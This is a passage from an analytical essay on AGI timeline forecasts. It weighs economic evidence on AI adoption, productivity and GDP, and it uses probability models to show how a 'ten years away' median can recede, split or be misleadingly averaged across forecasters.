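Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth continues at its familiar pace only if the elasticity is very close to 1. He also suggested why it might be. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes a multiple of the computing that the last one took. If most problems eventually become like that, a thousandfold increase, which is ten doublings, buys only ten equal steps. (He called such problems "polynomial", and commenters pointed out that he had the wrong word. The argument survives the correction.)

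In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. Quiggin (2026), an expanded version of the 2005 piece with the same title, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applies the question to AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies price their models. Tokens are getting much cheaper and demand is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to pay for the data centres. He finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, in which case investors will lose most of their money, but he says nobody can tell for sure.

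Purchases of AI chips rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025 while chips got cheaper, but this doesn't establish an elasticity far above 1. The buyers were betting on future demand, and the models were improving too, so customers weren't buying the same thing at a lower price. The change in what AI can do also limits Quiggin's argument. What people will pay for a better chatbot is a poor guide to what an employer would pay for an AI that can do an accountant's job, because the employer would compare its price with the accountant's salary. Quiggin allows for this, and expects AI to grow until it takes over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive.

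### How much people use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Both figures are shares of firms, so a company that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

Gallup's employee survey, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. Most employees who use AI at work therefore don't use it every day, and the gap between the two figures is probably the best single measure of how far adoption has got.

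For *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey asked companies whether AI had affected their operating profit at all. The share that said yes was unchanged at 37%. Profit is an imperfect test, since competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers, and a company that is still paying to reorganise may see costs first. Still, even a small effect would have counted, and most companies didn't report one.

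### GDP and productivity

The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated on 9 November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The gain is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards US GDP. The gain also comes from building AI's infrastructure rather than from using AI. Furman calls the signs that using AI has raised productivity "debatable and not large".

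Older figures can give a very different impression. An *Economist* article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, cites Furman's estimate that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That estimate presumably counted the spending without subtracting imports.

Economists disagree about whether labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has taken off. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thinks it has. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In this theory, measured productivity falls before it rises because businesses first put effort into reorganising, which the statistics don't count as output.

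The *Economist* article put the same year's growth at about 1.9%, just under the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* uses a higher figure, about 2.5%, but finds that the boom disappears after adjusting for business-cycle effects, such as how intensively firms were using their existing capacity.

A simple calculation shows why this is hard to settle. If, for illustration, 16% of workers use AI daily, as in Gallup's survey, it makes each of them 10% more productive, and they are typical workers, then output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.16 × 10%, or 1.6%. Spread over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, less than the gap between two estimates of growth in 2025. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, compares the situation to the 1980s,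 when the economist Robert Solow said that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Even the optimists are arguing about ordinary rates of growth. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average between 2020 and 2029. The Economic Innovation Group calculates in *Understanding AI and productivity* that a lasting rise in annual growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would leave GDP per person 7% higher after ten years. Transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, would mean growth of about 32% a year, so Brynjolfsson could win his bet even if AI's effect fell far short of that.

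Kurzweil has the same problem over a longer period. Between 2002 and 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. It may arise partly because GDP largely misses the value of free services such as search engines and chatbots, as RAND notes. That could hide a modest gain, but it could hardly hide growth of 32% a year.

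### Would more capable AI spread faster?

The surveys measure how people use current tools. If those tools fail unpredictably and need supervision, slow adoption is sensible, and a system without those faults might spread much faster. Narayanan, by contrast, suspects that companies that tried AI with little success have learned something about its limits that the industry hasn't. Both could be right, in which case adoption will speed up when the tools become more reliable.

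A system that can do a whole job may also need less reorganisation than one that does a third of it. Factories had to change because motors are very different from steam engines, but an AI that took instructions, used ordinary software and asked questions when stuck could fill a job designed for a person. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute is over whether AI will do everything a person can do, only better. If so, no jobs will be left for people; otherwise, some will. He sees no reason why AI would fall short of this, since developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train models on the recordings.

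This is a strong objection to the comparison with electricity, which could not manage a factory. But it goes too far in treating ability as the only thing that matters. A hospital may not be allowed to let an AI prescribe drugs, and a bank will want someone to hold responsible when a payment goes wrong. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite their good safety record. Such obstacles could delay change by years, but probably not by decades if new companies, with no old processes to protect, can undercut the firms that wait.

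AI research may not have to wait for any of this. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, in which each advance depends on feedback from real use. A laboratory that uses its own models has no outside customer to persuade and few rules to change. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled comes from a year in which most companies reported that AI had no effect on profit. The lack of effect on profit is therefore poor evidence against self-improvement. However, an AI that has improved itself will still need data and experience from outside the laboratory to be useful in a hospital.

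### When AI can do the work, and when it does

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the year when AI can do most people's work with the year when it has transformed the economy, which may come much later. The panels with medians around 2050 were forecasting what AI would be able to do, as was Kurzweil with 2029. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, and Narayanan's couple of decades also refers to effects. Kurzweil and Narayanan could both be right if AGI arrived in 2029 and the transformation in 2046.

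The adoption, profit and GDP figures are good evidence about AI's economic effects so far. They count strongly against predictions that AI would transform the economy by 2026, and they give some support to predictions of a long delay. They are only weak evidence about when AI will be able to do the work, because a company can leave a capable tool unused. METR's time horizons show that AI's ability at well-defined software tasks is growing quickly, but they don't measure how soon a law firm will reorganise.

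Critics of the normal-technology view sometimes accept that AI's economic effects will be slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Someone choosing a career can reasonably plan around the date of the economic effects, but someone worried about losing control of a superintelligent system needs to know when a laboratory will build one, which may happen without any warning in the GDP figures.

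## What "ten years away" means

Even when a forecaster specifies the milestone, a single date leaves out most of what they believe. "Ten years away" usually means a median of ten years, but people with very different beliefs can share that median, and those beliefs determine whether it is a mistake to say "ten years" again ten years later.

### The same chance every year

Suppose AGI has the same chance p of arriving in every year, whatever happened before. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a median of ten years,

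(1 − p)¹⁰ = ½, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

Someone who believed this in 2016 would have given a median date of 2026. If AGI had not arrived by then, the same calculation would give 2036. There was always an even chance that the date would move like this without the forecaster changing their mind, so a receding date is not an error in itself.

It becomes one if the forecaster's other beliefs imply a different date. Few people would claim to know the yearly chance exactly. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, treats each year since 1956 as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI, so each year without AGI is evidence that the chance is low. In the simplest version of his model, if the estimated chance for the first year is 1/X, the estimate after n years without AGI is 1/(X + n). Under this model, a forecaster who starts with a median of ten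 years should have a median of twenty more years after ten years without AGI.

In other searches, each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. AI research may be like this if developers are working through a short list of missing abilities.

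| Belief in 2016 | Median in 2016 | Median in 2026 without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A known chance, the same every year | 2026 | 2036 |
| An unknown chance, the same every year | 2026 | 2046 |
| Certain within 20 years, each year equally likely | 2026 | 2031 |

Only someone who holds the belief in the top row should say "ten years" both times. Karpathy based his decade on a list of weaknesses, so the wait he forecasts should shrink as developers fix them, unless the remaining ones turn out to be harder than he thought. A very long wait is also evidence against the belief in the top row. At 6.7% a year, the chance of waiting fifty years is 1 in 32, so anyone who had been saying "ten years" since 1976 should have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance by now.

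### Same median, different beliefs

A forecaster can also have a median of ten years while thinking AGI is unlikely to arrive around year ten. Suppose they put 48% on the next four years, because AI may soon automate its own research. If that doesn't happen, they think present methods will have reached their limits, so they spread the other 52% evenly over years 8 to 48, or 1.3% a year. The cumulative probability is still 48% at year 8 and reaches 50% about a year and a half later, so the median is about 9.5 years, or mid-2036.

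The table compares this split forecast with a constant yearly chance and with a bell curve that has a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of three.

| Forecast | Within 4 years | Years 7 to 13 | After year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, 10 ± 3 years | 2% | 68% | Practically zero |
| 6.7% every year | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| Split | 48% | 6.5% | 36% |

Most people who hear "about ten years" probably picture something like the bell curve. The split forecaster thinks AGI has only a 6.5% chance of arriving between years 7 and 13.

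The split forecaster's median is also unstable. It jumps to nearly 16 years if they move ten percentage points from the early years to the late ones after a disappointing model, and falls below four years if they move four points the other way after a good one. Journalists would report either as a dramatic change of view, though most people couldn't justify their own estimates to within four points.

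Patel held a milder version of this view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025), he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. He also wrote that AGI was "either this decade or bust", because he expected the yearly chance of reaching it to fall sharply once growth in computing slowed after 2030. His median date was therefore two years after the end of the period he thought most promising.

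### Erdil's 2040

Erdil's forecast has a similar structure. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he also gives a chance of up to 20% of an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement) before 2029. Suppose that chance is 20%, and that an explosion would bring full automation within about four years. Slower progress would then have to add another 30 percentage points to reach 50% by 2040. In the 80% of cases without an explosion before 2029, a constant chance of about 4% a year from 2029 would be enough.

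If 2029 then arrives without an explosion, the same 4% a year gives a median of 2045, five years later than Erdil's earlier date, even though he wouldn't have changed his mind about anything. With a 10% chance of an explosion, the lower end of his range, the new median would be 2042. If he instead came to put the chance of an explosion at 40%, and kept his view of slower progress, his median would fall to 2033.

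Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion above 50%, so his dates are much earlier. But the median dates exaggerate the disagreement. By Patel's account, the two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either one justified a serious plan.

### Averaging the extremes

People often defend a middle date by saying that it averages the extremes, and averaging has a good record. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1906 visited a contest to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the true weight. In fifty years of research since the 1960s, statisticians have found simple averages hard to beat.

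Averages work best when some people guess too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel. They work much less well when people make the same error. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average of N forecasts has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If forecasters are typically wrong by ten years and their errors are independent, averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the typical error to one year. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the typical error is still 7.1 years, and adding a million more forecasters would hardly reduce it.

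AGI forecasters rely on much the same evidence and read one another, so their errors are almost certainly correlated. A participant in the published discussion *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits having been strongly influenced by whoever they had talked to most recently. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is, forecasters who rely on them will all err towards early dates, and averaging their forecasts won't correct the error.

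Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, tests a partial remedy for shared information. Each person gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's. If f is the average estimate and g is the average guess about others, the corrected figure is 3f − 2g. The idea is that people expect others to know only what is common knowledge, so the gap between f and g shows which way their private knowledge moved their estimates. If a panel's dates averaged 2045 and its members expected others to average 2050, the corrected date would be 2035. The method beat the simple average in all twelve experiments, but these involved calories, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball and trivia. It can't help if the answer depends on information nobody has, which may well be true of AGI.

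A more basic problem with averaging these forecasts is that they are for different milestones, whereas Galton's visitors were all judging the same ox. Legg expects "Minimal AGI" before 2028 and Erdil expects full automation in 2040. The midpoint, about 2034, would not be the date of either milestone even if both men were exactly right.

Even when two people mean the same thing, their combined forecast depends on what is averaged. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 3 years, give or take 1, and another in 17 years, give or take 5. One method is to average the years by which each forecaster reaches 10% probability, then do the same for 50% and 90%. For two bell curves, this gives a new bell curve of 10 ± 3 years. It puts 68% of its probability between years 7 and 13, far more than either forecaster does, since the early one gives those years practically no chance and the late one gives them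 19%.

The other method is to average their probabilities year by year, which gives those middle years 9.5%. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) plots the same contrast for another pair of bell curves: averaging the probabilities keeps two peaks, while averaging the dates produces one peak between them. Wang and colleagues give the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of averaged probabilities. With equal weights, it is the average of the two variances plus the square of each mean's distance from the overall mean:

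(1² + 5²)/2 + 7² = 13 + 49 = 62

The standard deviation is about 8 years, and nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the disagreement itself.

Statisticians disagree about whether it is better to average forecasters' probabilities or their dates. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated experts gives a range that is wider than it needs to be. But averaging probabilities can help when experts are overconfident, and AI forecasters have been badly surprised in both directions, so some extra width is probably an improvement. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) suggests testing which method works better on the problem at hand. Nobody can do that for AGI yet, because there are no successes to test against. Averaging probabilities does preserve disagreement among forecasters that averaging dates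 would hide.

### Delay or hype

People who expect AGI sooner object that a ten-year date encourages delay. Mowshowitz wrote of Karpathy's estimate that a decade "seems like an eternity" for working agents. A politician who hears "ten years" may reasonably conclude that a successor will have to deal with the problem. But even if the chance of AGI is a constant 6.7% each year, there is a 24% chance that it arrives within four years, and few governments would ignore a risk of that size in any other field.

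The decade view can also look like hype that passes for moderation because others have made more extreme claims. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner recalls that predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim that needed strong evidence. Her example is a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky took 8,500 words to justify a chance of just over 10% by 2036. A forecaster who puts that chance at 50% can now seem cautious.

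Being in the middle is a weak reason to choose a date, since the middle moves whenever the forecasts at either end do. In his model, Davidson used only how long people had been trying to build AGI without success and the growth in researchers and computing. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Raising that estimate to 50% requires specific evidence about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. There is now a lot of such evidence, but forecasters have to justify the decade view with it rather than treat that view as the default.

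Some critics give much lower odds. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, because AI systems learn far less efficiently than people. A constant 6.7% chance each year gives 34% by the same date. Inefficient learning is a good reason to doubt early dates, but a probability as low as Bouchard's leaves almost no room for a new method or for a mistake about what AGI needs.

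### Planning with a range

The best reply to both objections is to give a range of dates with probabilities. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in either early or late dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, which fits the decade view, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

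Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, whose median at the time was 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% during later terms. By that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

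The shape of a forecast also affects which projects are worth starting now. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. Among the three forecasts that share a median of about ten years, the chance that the book comes too late is 5% on the bell curve, 29% with a constant yearly chance and 48% on the split forecast.

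Wide ranges, however, are hard to prove wrong. Ord's would miss only if transformative AI came before 2029 or after 2126. One remedy is to forecast the steps in between. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four and 75% that it takes less than ten. People can begin to check those figures once AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs.

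Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several scenarios and to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider the scenarios with later dates. The two events they suggest are AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If METR's latest trend continues, AI will succeed at half of two-week software tasks by about March 2027.
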